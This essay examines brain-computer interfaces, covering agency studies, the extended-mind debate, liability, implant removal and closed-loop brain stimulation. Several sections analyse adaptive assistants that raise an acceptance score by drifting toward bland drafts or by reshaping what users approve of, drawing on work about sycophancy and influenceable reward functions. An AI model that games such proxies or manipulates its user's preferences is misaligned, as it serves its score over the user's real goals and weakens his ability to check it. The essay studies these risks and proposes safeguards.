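Interviews depend on how people choose to describe their experience. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) also used a less direct measure in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*. When people press a key voluntarily and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the delay as shorter than when something else moves their finger. Psychologists therefore take shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, the experience of causing an action oneself.

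In the first experiment, 27 healthy adults pressed a key with their own finger. They then kept still and made a robotic hand press it by imagining a hand movement, which a decoder detected from their EEG. On average, their estimates of the delay were about the same for their own hand and the robotic one. Caspar and colleagues conclude that people can feel agency without any sensation from their muscles.

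That average combines two opposite differences that cancel out. After the shortest delay, participants estimated 210 milliseconds for their own hand and 290 for the robotic one, which would suggest less agency with the robot. After the longest delay, the order reversed, with estimates of 624 milliseconds for their own hand and 541 for the robotic one. The experiment also had no condition in which a hand moved without the participant's involvement. As Caspar and colleagues acknowledge, the results therefore can't establish how much agency people felt over the robotic hand.

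In the second experiment, 30 new participants used the robotic hand on two days. The decoder told imagined movement from rest only about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Participants who felt more in control during the task scored higher on a later questionnaire about agency (correlation 0.90) and about whether the hand felt like part of their body (0.45). The correlation with agency is almost guaranteed, because the agency questions are also about control. The correlation with ownership is more informative, although it doesn't show that better control caused the hand to feel like their own.

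Nobody told participants how accurate their decoder was, but those with better decoders tended to feel more in control. Accuracy accounted for about 19 percent of the differences in perceived control in the first experiment and 9 percent in the second. A user's feeling of control is therefore only weak evidence of real control. It is even weaker evidence of control over an assistant that handles whole conversations, because these participants only had to notice whether a finger moved when they wanted it to.

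### Otto's notebook

Whether a device is part of someone's mind is a different question from how it feels. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argued that a mind can include objects outside the body. Their argument rests on what philosophers now call the parity principle, which holds that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if people would readily call it thinking were it inside the head.

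Clark and Chalmers's first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Mentally rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit, which they could also do in their heads. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Anyone who counts the implant's rotation as thinking, but not the rotation on the screen, needs a reason other than location.

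Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address and walks there too. People would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook serves the same purpose as her memory.

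They name four features that make the notebook a good case:

- Otto has it with him all the time and rarely acts without consulting it.
- He can get the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They consider the first three crucial but aren't sure about the last, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously endorsing them.

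In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that two things can be closely connected without one being part of the other. A nerve makes a muscle contract, for example, but the nerve isn't part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that one thing is part of another because the two are connected. They illustrate it with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

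Adams and Aizawa argue that a process counts as thinking because of what happens inside it, and that thinking must involve states whose meaning doesn't come from convention. The ink in Otto's notebook refers to 53rd Street only because people have agreed on what the marks mean, whereas the meaning of Inga's brain states doesn't depend on any such agreement. However, they admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

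Clark replies that a pencil doesn't have to think to be part of a mind, since no single neuron thinks either. The person and the tool only have to form a thinking system together. This answers the joke, but Clark still has to explain why Otto's notebook belongs to that system and the lamp he reads it by doesn't.

### What counts as part of the mind?

A decoder that stays fixed after calibration is hard to count as part of the user's mind, even by the parity principle. A speech decoder does roughly the job that the nerves and muscles of Casey Harrell's mouth did before he had ALS. If those were part of his body but not his mind, the decoder should be classified the same way.

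The language model that chooses between "coffee" and "cigarette" is a better candidate, because finding the right word is a mental process when a brain does it. But Harrell checks his sentences instead of automatically endorsing them, so the language model isn't part of his mind by the notebook test. It would come closer to passing if he stopped checking, but that would leave him worse off.

A decoder that keeps learning isn't disqualified from being part of the user just because it changes, since brains change too. Who makes the changes seems to matter more. Harrell's software retrains on sentences he has marked as correct, much as Otto writes in his own notebook. If a company replaced the decoder overnight with one trained on other people's speech, that would be more like a stranger writing in Otto's notebook while he slept. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information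 that someone had planted in the notebook, but don't answer. Requiring past endorsement would exclude the planted information, which is a good reason to keep that condition for devices.

The hardest case is an assistant with its own training objective. Suppose a company trains an assistant to draft replies and rewards it each time the user accepts one. The assistant is always available and easy to use, and after a few months the user sends most drafts without much thought. It then has all three features that Clark and Chalmers consider crucial. But the user has not previously endorsed the content of each draft, because the assistant has only just written it. The assistant's training also rewarded acceptance whether or not a draft said what the user meant.

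Clark and Chalmers wouldn't exclude the assistant from the user's mind just because it pursues a goal of its own. They accept that a spouse or an accountant could hold some of a person's beliefs if the person trusts and relies on them enough. An accountant who is stealing from a client can meet that standard until the client finds out.

Clark has since applied the idea to AI. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that humans naturally build "hybrid thinking systems", and that recognising this should change how people see AI's threats and promises. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark says he expects people to get used to extending their minds with personalised AI. But according to *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, he has also written that the organism remains the "core and currently the most active element" of an extended mind. It is harder to call users the most active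 element when they only pick one of four drafts and the assistant supplies every word.

*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate category for generative AI, somewhere between carrying out one's own intention and extending one's mind with a tool. Its examples are drawing and writing, and the risks it considers include loss of authenticity and creative atrophy. A separate category seems right for the assistant that drafts replies, because it resembles a ghostwriter more than a notebook, and people can be very close to a ghostwriter without sharing a mind.

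### Musk's extra layer

Elon Musk hopes to add an AI layer to the brain that "feels like it's part of you", according to a 2017 essay by Tim Urban that niplav quotes. Musk calls it a tertiary layer because people already have two: the limbic system, which is involved in emotions and drives, and the cortex, which does most of what people call thinking.

Urban explains that a hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". In the same way, someone whose AI layer solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves. If the AI disagreed with a plan, they would feel torn about the plan. Urban says he kept picturing a voice in his head at first, and understood the idea only when he stopped thinking of the AI as something separate.

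niplav objects that the limbic system isn't an optimiser with its own goals that is smarter than the cortex. If a man on a diet asks his wife to hide the biscuits, his hunger can't plan around that, but an AI layer with a different goal might. It could learn that he gives in when he is tired and suggest the biscuits at eleven at night, and on Musk's account the suggestion would feel like his own idea.

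In Maureen McHugh's novel *China Mountain Zhang*, which Clark and Chalmers cite, a character connects to a computer system that answers his questions directly in his mind. At first he can tell which thoughts are his because the system's information comes only while he is plugged in. When it keeps coming after he unplugs, he wonders, "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?" If the interface had felt completely like him, he would have lost his easiest way of finding out. Users also can't tell from feeling at one with an AI whether merging could make its goals match theirs.

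### Who is responsible when the arm slips?

Suppose a man is pouring tea with a robotic arm, and the arm tips the pot over a visitor's hand. If the arm is part of him, it may seem to follow that he burned the visitor.

Members of the public might agree. Coenen (2022), in *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, describes a German survey that found strong support for holding BCI users responsible for what they do through the device. He adds that, according to another study by the same researchers, users tend to deny responsibility for failed or harmful actions. That study seems to be the interview study with Walter and Nicole, which Zhao and Lin cite for the opposite claim, that users tend to blame themselves. The interviews contain examples of both responses. Kögel and colleagues suggest that the actions of human and machine may be so intertwined that it makes little sense to hold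 either one responsible for the whole.

But someone has to pay for the visitor's treatment, and the law on ordinary arms offers some guidance on who. Courts don't usually convict a man of assault because his arm jerked in a spasm, even though the arm is his. They may hold him responsible if he knew about the risk and ignored it, as when someone with uncontrolled seizures drives a car. A BCI user who didn't know his decoder could misfire is like the man with the spasm, while one who knew it misfired every day and still poured boiling water next to a child is more like the driver. If an AI copilot steered the arm towards the wrong cup, the company that built it is a more obvious target for a claim than either user.

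In all these cases the answer depends on what the user intended, what he knew and what he could have prevented. Whether the arm is part of him makes very little difference. Treating it as part of him could even do harm, because a manufacturer might argue that the user's own arm caused the injury, and someone like Wolfgang, who already assumes that errors are his fault, might accept that. A log that stored the decoder's estimate separately from the copilot's correction would help an investigator find out what happened.

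### Removing a device its user wants to keep

People who join an implant trial often sign a form agreeing to have the device removed at the end. Zhao and Lin argue that this consent can lose some of its authority, because nobody can know before the operation what living with the implant will be like. The participant may come to depend on it and experience it as part of herself, and removing it may then harm her in a way she couldn't have appreciated when she signed.

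Zhao and Lin accept that the original consent can be valid for the surgery, the research and even the planned end of the trial. They deny only that it permanently settles the question of removal. They also concede that a serious illness or the birth of a child can change what a person wants as deeply as an implant can. In their view, an implant differs because removing it may take away something through which the person acts.

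One objection is that people sometimes bind their future selves on purpose, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Zhao and Lin reply that doctors don't normally enforce an advance directive against a competent patient who has changed her mind. They see no reason to treat a BCI user as less competent just because her preferences changed after the operation.

Zhao and Lin's argument relies too heavily on incorporation. Suppose Nicole and Neil each need a robotic arm to eat, but Nicole considers hers part of her and Neil considers his a tool. It would be unfair to give Nicole a stronger right to keep her arm, because Neil would also go hungry without his. For most users, dependence is a better basis for protection than a feeling of unity, and it is easier to check. Zhao and Lin's procedure allows for this, because the first step is to ask whether the participant depends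 on the device or identifies with it, and either is enough to continue.

The next step in the procedure is to establish whether keeping the device is safe, what the participant wants, and whether anyone can maintain it. She keeps it if all the answers favour doing so, which means that leaving the study would no longer automatically mean giving up the implant. Zhao and Lin also want researchers to renew consent at set points, such as when the user has gained reliable control and when the trial is about to end.

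Current practice makes removal the easier option. Hubei province in China has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive BCI, but there is no matching arrangement for keeping one. Zhao and Lin cite a study of 23 researchers and 21 trial participants that found no clear standard for what should happen to implants after a trial. They also list good reasons for caution about keeping them, including infection, the chance that an old implant will get in the way of a better one, and the possibility that the manufacturer will close. To be of much use, a right to keep an implant would have to come with maintenance, such as battery replacement.

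Some lawyers and ethicists want new "neurorights" to cover such cases. Cassinadri and Ienca argue, according to Zhao and Lin, that forced removal violates rights to mental integrity and psychological continuity. They base this on the claim that Patient R's implant met the conditions for being part of her extended mind. Bublitz replies that existing rights, such as bodily integrity and freedom of thought, cover the main threats. He seems to be right about implants in the head, since a surgeon already needs a competent patient's consent to operate.

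Software is a harder case because a company can take it away without surgery. If Harrell's speech decoder ran on a company's servers, the company could silence him by closing his account, and a right to bodily integrity would do little to protect him. New Scientist reports that Clark himself worries about people extending their minds into online services that a power cut or cyberattack could shut down. Giving users a working copy of their decoder would protect them better than declaring it part of their minds.

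Finding out what the user wants is also difficult if he can only answer through the device. Suppose a doctor asks a man with a speech BCI whether he wants to keep it, and his attempt to answer is unclear. The language model completes the sentence, and if most users in its training data were happy with their devices, "Yes, I want to keep it" will have a high prior probability. The doctor should ask again with the language model turned off, or let him answer with his eyes if he can still move them.

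### Trust makes a device harder to question

Counting an interface as part of the user would give them some protection from outsiders. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If a court accepted this, a company might need Harrell's permission before changing his decoder, as a surgeon does before operating on him.

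Counting the interface as part of the user would not fix a fault already in the device. Many things that are undoubtedly part of a person work against him, such as an unwilling addict's craving. Protecting the interface as part of the user could also make the fault harder to find. If an assistant's records counted as its user's private thoughts, the company could cite his privacy when a regulator asked whether the assistant favoured certain advertisers. Users should therefore be able to open the records to an inspector without the company's agreement.

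The bigger problem is trust. In a version of the conditions that Adams and Aizawa quote from Clark, a person should find information from the resource about as trustworthy as a clear memory, and should not usually examine it critically. This is a reasonable description of how people use their memories, but it would be a dangerous target for engineers, because the better an assistant met it, the fewer of its mistakes the user would catch. Suppose 5 of every 100 drafts contain something the user doesn't mean, and he notices whenever he reads a draft carefully. He would catch all five by reading every draft, but if he trusted the assistant and read only one in ten, he would miss four or five.

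New Scientist describes a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the list later contained a word they hadn't typed, they were highly confident that it had been there all along. Having written the list themselves probably made them less suspicious. A user whose assistant writes in his style may be similarly unsuspicious of words he didn't write.

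Developers could measure how much a user still checks the assistant's drafts by occasionally showing him one that is deliberately wrong, such as one that accepts an invitation he has already turned down. The software would record whether he noticed the error, and block the message if he tried to send it. Some airports test their baggage screeners similarly, with fake images of weapons. The user would have to agree to this in advance, and the test drafts would need to be rare enough not to waste much of his time. If he began to miss most of them, the assistant could slow down and ask him to confirm anything important, even if it felt like part of him.

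## How can an interface drift away from what its user wants?

A user who stops checking his assistant's drafts also changes what the assistant learns. If the software counts every draft he sends as a success, a draft he sent unread trains it the same way as one he liked. Over months, the drafts can move away from what he means, even if he never objects and the company intends no harm.

An interface that stimulates the brain can also change what its user wants, so that he ends up satisfied with a result he would once have rejected.

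### When the score rises and the user loses

Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calls the problem with the drafts neuroadaptive overfitting. The assistance adapts to the user over repeated use, a short-term measure of success rises, and something he cares about in the longer run falls:

ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0

P is the short-term measure, or proxy, such as how often the user accepts a suggestion. G is the lasting goal, such as sending messages the user stands by, and Δ is the change as the assistance adapts. Researchers have to choose G before measuring, because afterwards they could nearly always find something that had got worse.

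The name comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Nagarajan also compares the problem to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots trained on people's ratings to flatter them.

Suppose a man who types nine characters a minute sends 100 replies a month. For each reply, his assistant offers one draft, which he either sends or replaces with his own words. Some drafts are specific ("I can't on Friday, I'm seeing my daughter") and others are merely agreeable ("Sounds good!"). Specific drafts are often wrong, so he sends only 50 of every 100, but a week later he still stands by 48 of those 50. He sends 80 of every 100 agreeable drafts, because they are rarely bad enough to justify several minutes of typing, but a week later he still stands by only 56 of those 80. He always stands by the replies he wrote himself.

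| Drafts the assistant offers | Drafts sent, per 100 replies | Replies he later stands by, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All specific | 50 | 98 |
| Half of each | 65 | 87 |
| All agreeable | 80 | 76 |

The assistant begins by writing equal numbers of agreeable and specific drafts, and learns from what he sends. He sends the agreeable ones more often, so it gradually stops writing the specific ones. P rises by 15 points and G falls by 11. If the company tracks only the middle column, it will think the assistant is getting better.

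The same loss could have other causes, which need other remedies. If the decoder had misread his brain activity, a better decoder would help, but the loss in the example could happen even with a perfect one. If the company had offered only agreeable drafts from the first day, he would be just as badly off, but Nagarajan would call that over-assistance because nothing adapted. And if the drafts had stayed the same while he read them less and less carefully, the problem would be his over-reliance on the assistant.

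Over-reliance and overfitting are harder to separate in practice than Nagarajan's definitions suggest, because each can make the other worse. A user who reads less carefully sends more bad drafts, and the software learns to write more of them. Researchers could partly separate the two by including some drafts from the original version of the assistant among those the user sees in the sixth month. If he sends more of the bad drafts from that version than he did at first, he has changed, whether or not the software has.

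Or he may prefer the new arrangement. He now writes 15 fewer replies a month himself, which saves about 67 minutes if each would have been 40 characters long. To save that time, he might put up with 11 more replies that he doesn't quite stand by. Nagarajan accepts that some users may deliberately put speed ahead of control. G was the wrong goal for such a user, so he should have a say in choosing the goal.

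### Movement, rehabilitation and stimulation

Task success and smoothness are tempting proxies for what the user of a robotic arm wants. An AI copilot usually moves more smoothly than a noisy decoder, so a copilot that adapted to improve these scores would tend to take over more of the steering. The user would reach more cups but be less able to do anything the copilot hadn't predicted. Someone looking only at success rates could easily miss this loss of control. Nagarajan cites research on co-adaptation, the mutual adjustment of user and decoder, in which changes to the decoder altered how hard people had to work even when their performance barely changed.

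Less effort is usually welcome in speech and movement, but it can defeat the purpose of rehabilitation. A woman relearning to open her hand after a stroke needs to attempt the movement and get it partly wrong in order to learn. Suppose her robotic glove supplies 30 percent of the force in the first week, and she completes 12 of 20 repetitions. By the sixth week it supplies 80 percent and she completes all 20. Her completion rate looks excellent, but her own share of the force has fallen from 70 percent to 20, and she would have to try without the glove to find out whether her hand had recovered at all.

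In brain stimulation, quick relief or a change in a brain signal is a proxy for the user's lasting goal, which is to stay well without serious side effects. A device could suppress a signal that accompanies low mood while the illness continues.

Nagarajan presents no data and reports no case of neuroadaptive overfitting, so it is still a prediction, though a plausible one because software that learns from clicks has a similar weakness. The problem can arise only in a BCI with an assistant that keeps learning from its user, and few BCIs have one. Casey Harrell's speech system does keep learning, but from sentences he has marked as correct, which is a much better guide than whether he let them through.

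### Fast, guarded or slow

Nagarajan's remedy is a gate, a piece of software that decides how much the assistant may do at each moment:

mₜ = π(Eₜ, Uₜ, Sₜ, Fₜ, Gₜ)

Here mₜ is the mode at time t (fast, guarded or slow), and π is the rule that picks it. The rule uses the decoder's evidence (E), its uncertainty (U), the stakes (S), the user's state, such as fatigue (F), and the goals that the user or a clinician has set (G).

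If a user is clearly trying to say "thanks" to his carer, the gate would select the fast mode and the assistant would finish the word. If the signal fits both "Friday" and "Sunday", the guarded mode would show him both. If he seems to be agreeing to an operation, the slow mode would ask him to confirm it, or leave him to write the answer without help. In rehabilitation, the slow mode might make the glove wait for the patient to try harder.

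The gate needn't take much time. Suppose a user sends 100 messages a day, of which 80 go through the fast mode, 15 need a guarded choice lasting 5 seconds and 5 need a slow confirmation lasting 30 seconds. The checks would add less than four minutes to his day. If the gate misclassified the stakes and sent 50 messages through the slow mode, the confirmations would take 25 minutes and he would probably switch the gate off.

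Judging the stakes may be the hardest part. "Sure, come over" is harmless when a man says it to his neighbour, but not when he says it to a brother he has asked to stay away. Fatigue is also difficult to handle, because a tired user needs more help and is worse at checking it. Nagarajan lists fatigue as a reason for more caution, but also counts relief from fatigue among the benefits of fast assistance.

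The gate could also overfit. If it learned from how often users dismissed its questions, it would stop asking, and it would stop soonest for people who dismissed questions without reading them. So the rule for when to ask shouldn't adapt to dismissals. Users could change it themselves, perhaps at a monthly review, when they aren't in the middle of a conversation.

Nagarajan calls the gate a testable framework but doesn't specify thresholds or an algorithm. One proposed test compares outputs from the same decoded brain activity with no completion, ordinary completion, and completion that accounts for uncertainty. This test would miss any drift that develops through use. To detect such drift, Nagarajan suggests comparing fixed assistance, assistance that maximises performance, and assistance that responds to uncertainty or stakes, then withdrawing the assistance to see what users can still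 do.

One person could supply enough data for such a trial by switching between policies. In the invented example, the share of replies he stands by falls from 87 to 76 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of that size, researchers would need about 190 later judgments under each policy, assuming the judgments are independent. At two judgments a day, that would take about three months per policy. If acceptance rose under the performance-maximising policy while endorsement stayed level, the worry would look exaggerated, at least for him.

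### A choice between moving and thinking clearly

The man with the agreeable drafts can still say, when asked, that they aren't what he meant, but an implant that stimulates the brain can alter the judgment he would need to recognize this.

Albert Leentjens and colleagues described an extreme case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). A 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease was manic after three years of deep brain stimulation through electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. He behaved chaotically, had an inflated idea of his own importance and had run up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight came back, but his Parkinson's became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed, and they found no setting that controlled his Parkinson's without making him manic.

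The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind but no stimulation, or on a psychiatric ward with stimulation that let his body work acceptably but made him manic. The doctors considered him competent to decide while the stimulation was off, so they relied on the choice he made then. He chose the stimulation and was admitted to a chronic psychiatric ward under a legal order.

While his mind was clear, the patient chose a state in which he would lose that clarity. This differs from the common worry that an implant will overrule the person someone was before getting it. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, describes a disagreement about the case. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer thinks the patient's decision was more about authenticity, or being himself, while Walter Glannon discusses it in terms of autonomy. Richter finds such interpretations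 somewhat speculative and notes that Kraemer's rests on one patient's testimony. The distinction between authenticity and autonomy matters because a person can competently choose a state in which he won't feel like himself.

*Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two Parkinson's patients who moved far better after surgery and complained of no side effects. Their families, however, reported harmful behaviour typical of hypomania, a milder form of mania, which the patients hadn't noticed. Changing the stimulation settings resolved the hypomania. If the doctors had relied on the patients' own reports, they would have counted both cases as complete successes.

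Switching off deep brain stimulation doesn't always reverse its psychological effects. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* reports a patient with no personal or family history of bipolar disorder whose mania continued long after the stimulation stopped.

### "A little happier"

In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published the case of a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, Synofzik tried different voltages after a battery change and asked the man to rate his feelings from 1 to 10.

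At 1 volt, the man rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts, the ratings were 3 and 6. At 4 volts, his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts, he found the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. The two agreed on 3 volts, where both ratings were close to normal.

Software that maximised the patient's ratings would have chosen 4 volts. The next day he asked for something similar himself. He felt fine but wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that a person should leave room for natural ups and downs. Synofzik and his colleagues later wrote that patients don't decide how to calibrate a pacemaker. Lone Frank, who wrote the Nautilus article, replies that few people understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on their own mood.

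Frank's reply is somewhat persuasive in this case. The man made his request at 3 volts, in an ordinary mood, with a fresh memory of what 4 volts felt like, so it is harder to dismiss the request as an effect of the stimulation. Still, he had felt 4 volts only briefly, in a clinic, and didn't know how a month of it would affect his work or his family. Synofzik and his colleagues didn't think that raising happiness this way was necessarily unethical. They objected that there was no evidence it would benefit him, and that the treatment was expensive.

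Other patients have enjoyed it too. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients, seven of whom had gone through hypomanic phases of about two days, usually after an increase in voltage. Most of the seven enjoyed the phase and wished it had lasted longer, though two found their high spirits a bit too much. In *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, Schermer discusses a patient who was very happy with her stimulation and considered it a success, although it hadn't reduced her symptoms and so had failed by her doctors' original measure.

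In a much older and more extreme case, described in the journal *Pain* in 1986, a middle-aged American woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She could trigger and adjust the stimulation herself, and she discovered that it was erotic at nearly full power. According to Nautilus, she spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years, she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene, and several times developed an irregular heartbeat from the stimulation. She had an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Eventually her family pushed her to get help.

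The device used no AI and did what she told it to every time, so judged one command at a time, it fit her perfectly. Nautilus doesn't report whether she wished she didn't want to press the button. That kind of second-order desire separates an unwilling addict from a willing one.

Doctors disagree about how likely such cases are with modern implants. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who stimulates a different region to relieve depression, expects that people with electrodes in the reward system will want more and more current. Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist who stimulates a pathway in that system, says he has never seen hypomania in those patients and that too much current feels at worst like too much coffee.

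### Closed-loop treatment of depression

In these cases, a doctor or the patient set the current. In closed-loop stimulation, software makes part of that decision based on a brain signal, so the signal becomes the proxy.

Psychiatrists have a good reason to try closed-loop stimulation, because constant stimulation has done poorly in careful trials. In *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, Krystal, Chang and colleagues summarise the two largest sham-controlled trials. In one, 20 percent of patients responded to real stimulation and 14 percent to the sham. In the other, the figures were 20 and 17 percent, and the sponsors stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to succeed.

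Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, treated a 36-year-old woman whose depression had begun in childhood. For ten days, temporary electrodes recorded from several brain regions while she rated her symptoms. Fast activity in her amygdala, a region involved in emotion, indicated with about 77 percent accuracy whether her symptoms were severe. The team then implanted a device that detected this activity and responded by stimulating another part of her brain for six seconds.

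Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days of treatment. Some months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. The amygdala signal accounted for 52 to 65 percent of the variation in her symptoms, depending on the scale, so it was a good proxy but left more than a third of the variation unexplained.

Several features of the device limited the damage a bad proxy could do. Each burst was too weak for her to feel, so she had no pleasant sensation to seek. The software detected the signal 468 times on an average day but could deliver at most 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes in total. Its rule was also fixed, so it never learned other ways to drive the amygdala signal down and, by Nagarajan's definition, couldn't overfit.

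One patient can't show that the approach works, and although her clinicians usually didn't know which settings they were assessing, sometimes they did. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes the larger trial she belonged to, which is still running and includes a blinded comparison of stimulation triggered by the signal with intermittent stimulation on a fixed schedule. If both work equally well, the signal adds nothing. The University of California, San Francisco has also started a study in people with bipolar depression (*Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*), for whom a device that lifts mood too far could be especially harmful.

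On 24 November 2026, a team at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou presented DeepAxtiv, which chooses a target in each patient's brain, measures signs of depression and adjusts the stimulation. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients responded within one to eight weeks and that five went into remission. The team compares this with international averages of 54 percent for response and 41 percent for remission, usually after one to two years.

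All six patients responded, but by the usual 95 percent standard that result is compatible with a true response rate as low as 54 percent, the average the team wants to beat. There was no control group. The best evidence comes from one 30-year-old woman whose symptoms changed markedly when the stimulation was turned off and eased when it was turned back on, though she may have known when it was on. An industry expert said that earlier depression patients with such implants had sometimes built up a tolerance or shown signs of bipolar illness during follow-up, according to the Chinese-language news report *治疗难治性抑郁症，浙大脑机接口研究团队有了新突破* (邹, 2026). Ruling this out in DeepAxtiv's patients will take years of observation.

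### Parkinson's patients who preferred the worse score

Companies already sell closed-loop stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The stimulation usually adjusts in response to beta activity, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second that tends to be stronger when movement is slow and stiff. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) tested this treatment at home in people already stable on constant stimulation.

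*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. The main measure was good time, the hours per day when treatment works and involuntary movements aren't troublesome. The better of two adaptive modes, which changes the current over minutes, added about 1.4 hours on average, but while 22 patients gained time, 13 lost it. Of the 45 people who entered the long-term phase, 44 stayed on adaptive stimulation, although their quality-of-life scores didn't change.

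About 45 percent of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though it gave them less good time than constant stimulation had. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that these patients may have valued steadier symptoms, fewer side effects at certain hours or a greater sense of control. If so, good time was only a proxy for what they wanted, and an algorithm that maximised it would have overridden their wishes. The preference may instead reflect a change in mood, which stimulating the subthalamic nucleus can cause. We can't tell from the preference alone which explanation is right.

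The device can also respond to the wrong thing. Heartbeats and movements can contaminate the beta signal and make the software raise or lower the current for no medical reason. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, the researchers had to correct faults of this kind. Six of the eight patients in that study chose to stay on the adaptive mode.

### Which self should the system serve?

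Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem mathematically. Most methods for training AI assume that a person has one fixed reward function, or set of wants. Carroll and colleagues let that function depend on his state of mind, θ, which the system's own actions can change. Leaving out his surroundings, the value of a series of actions a₁, a₂ and so on could then be any of these:

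by his earlier self: Σ R(θ₀, aₜ)

by his self at each moment: Σ R(θₜ, aₜ)

by his later self: Σ R(θ_end, aₜ)

For example, suppose an implant can lift a man's mood. In his ordinary state he doesn't want this, and he scores each day of it at −10. Once his mood is up, he scores each such day at +5. He gives a day without stimulation 0 in either state. Over ten days the totals are:

| Who does the scoring | Lift his mood | Leave him alone |
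|---|---|---|
| His earlier self | −100 | 0 |
| His self on each day | +35 | 0 |
| His later self | +50 | 0 |

In the middle row, the first day scores −10 because he is still in his ordinary state, and the other nine add a total of 45. A system that planned only three days ahead would get a total of zero from stimulating, while one that planned four or more days ahead would start stimulating. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of such cases, a system scored this way will change the person whenever the change produces a higher score per day in the long run and the system plans far enough ahead.

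Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable fix. The stimulation scores well even over a single day if his later self does the scoring. Systems that plan only for the short term also have their own faults, such as showing people clickbait, which gets a click today but loses their trust later.

The assistant that learned from accepted drafts is scored in much the same way as the middle row, so it can raise its score in two ways. It can write drafts the user likes, or it can make him easier to please, for example by getting him used to bland replies. The second can happen without anyone designing it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

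#### The earlier self

The best reason to trust the man's earlier judgment is that the implant hadn't influenced it. If the system isn't rewarded for his later approval, it has less incentive to produce that approval artificially.

But people are sometimes right to change their minds, and a system that served only the earlier self would keep working against the change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he was. Serving the earlier self can therefore change a person a great deal and leave him worse off by his own current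 standards.

#### The later self

The later self has more experience and has to live with the result. Many people with locked-in syndrome are probably happier than they once expected to be, and it would be wrong to treat them according to what they expected earlier.

Those people adapted to an illness, which wasn't designed to win their approval. A system scored on what its user ends up approving can raise its score by changing what he approves of. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots is similar, because people rate answers after reading them, and they see flattery as one result.

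#### The reflective self

A third option is to serve the judgment a person would reach if he were calm, well informed and had thought about both states. That judgment comes closest to what a value is, and using it avoids favoring a state just because it came first or last. But somebody has to work out what the judgment would be, because the scores don't contain it.

The table shows why. Suppose the man was well before, and the implant has made him manic. Then his −10 is the judgment to trust. Now suppose he was so depressed that he couldn't imagine feeling better and refused treatment, and the implant has restored his health. The scores could be the same, but most people would trust the +5. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the same mathematics can fit manipulation or welcome help. So although Leentjens's patient judged better with his stimulation turned down, the judgment made without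 stimulation isn't always the one to trust, because a severely depressed patient may judge better with it on.

#### Acting only when every self agrees

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring and find serious faults in all of them. The most cautious allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to doing nothing. That rules out the stimulation in the table, and often every other action too, which is safe but useless for a patient who needs treatment.

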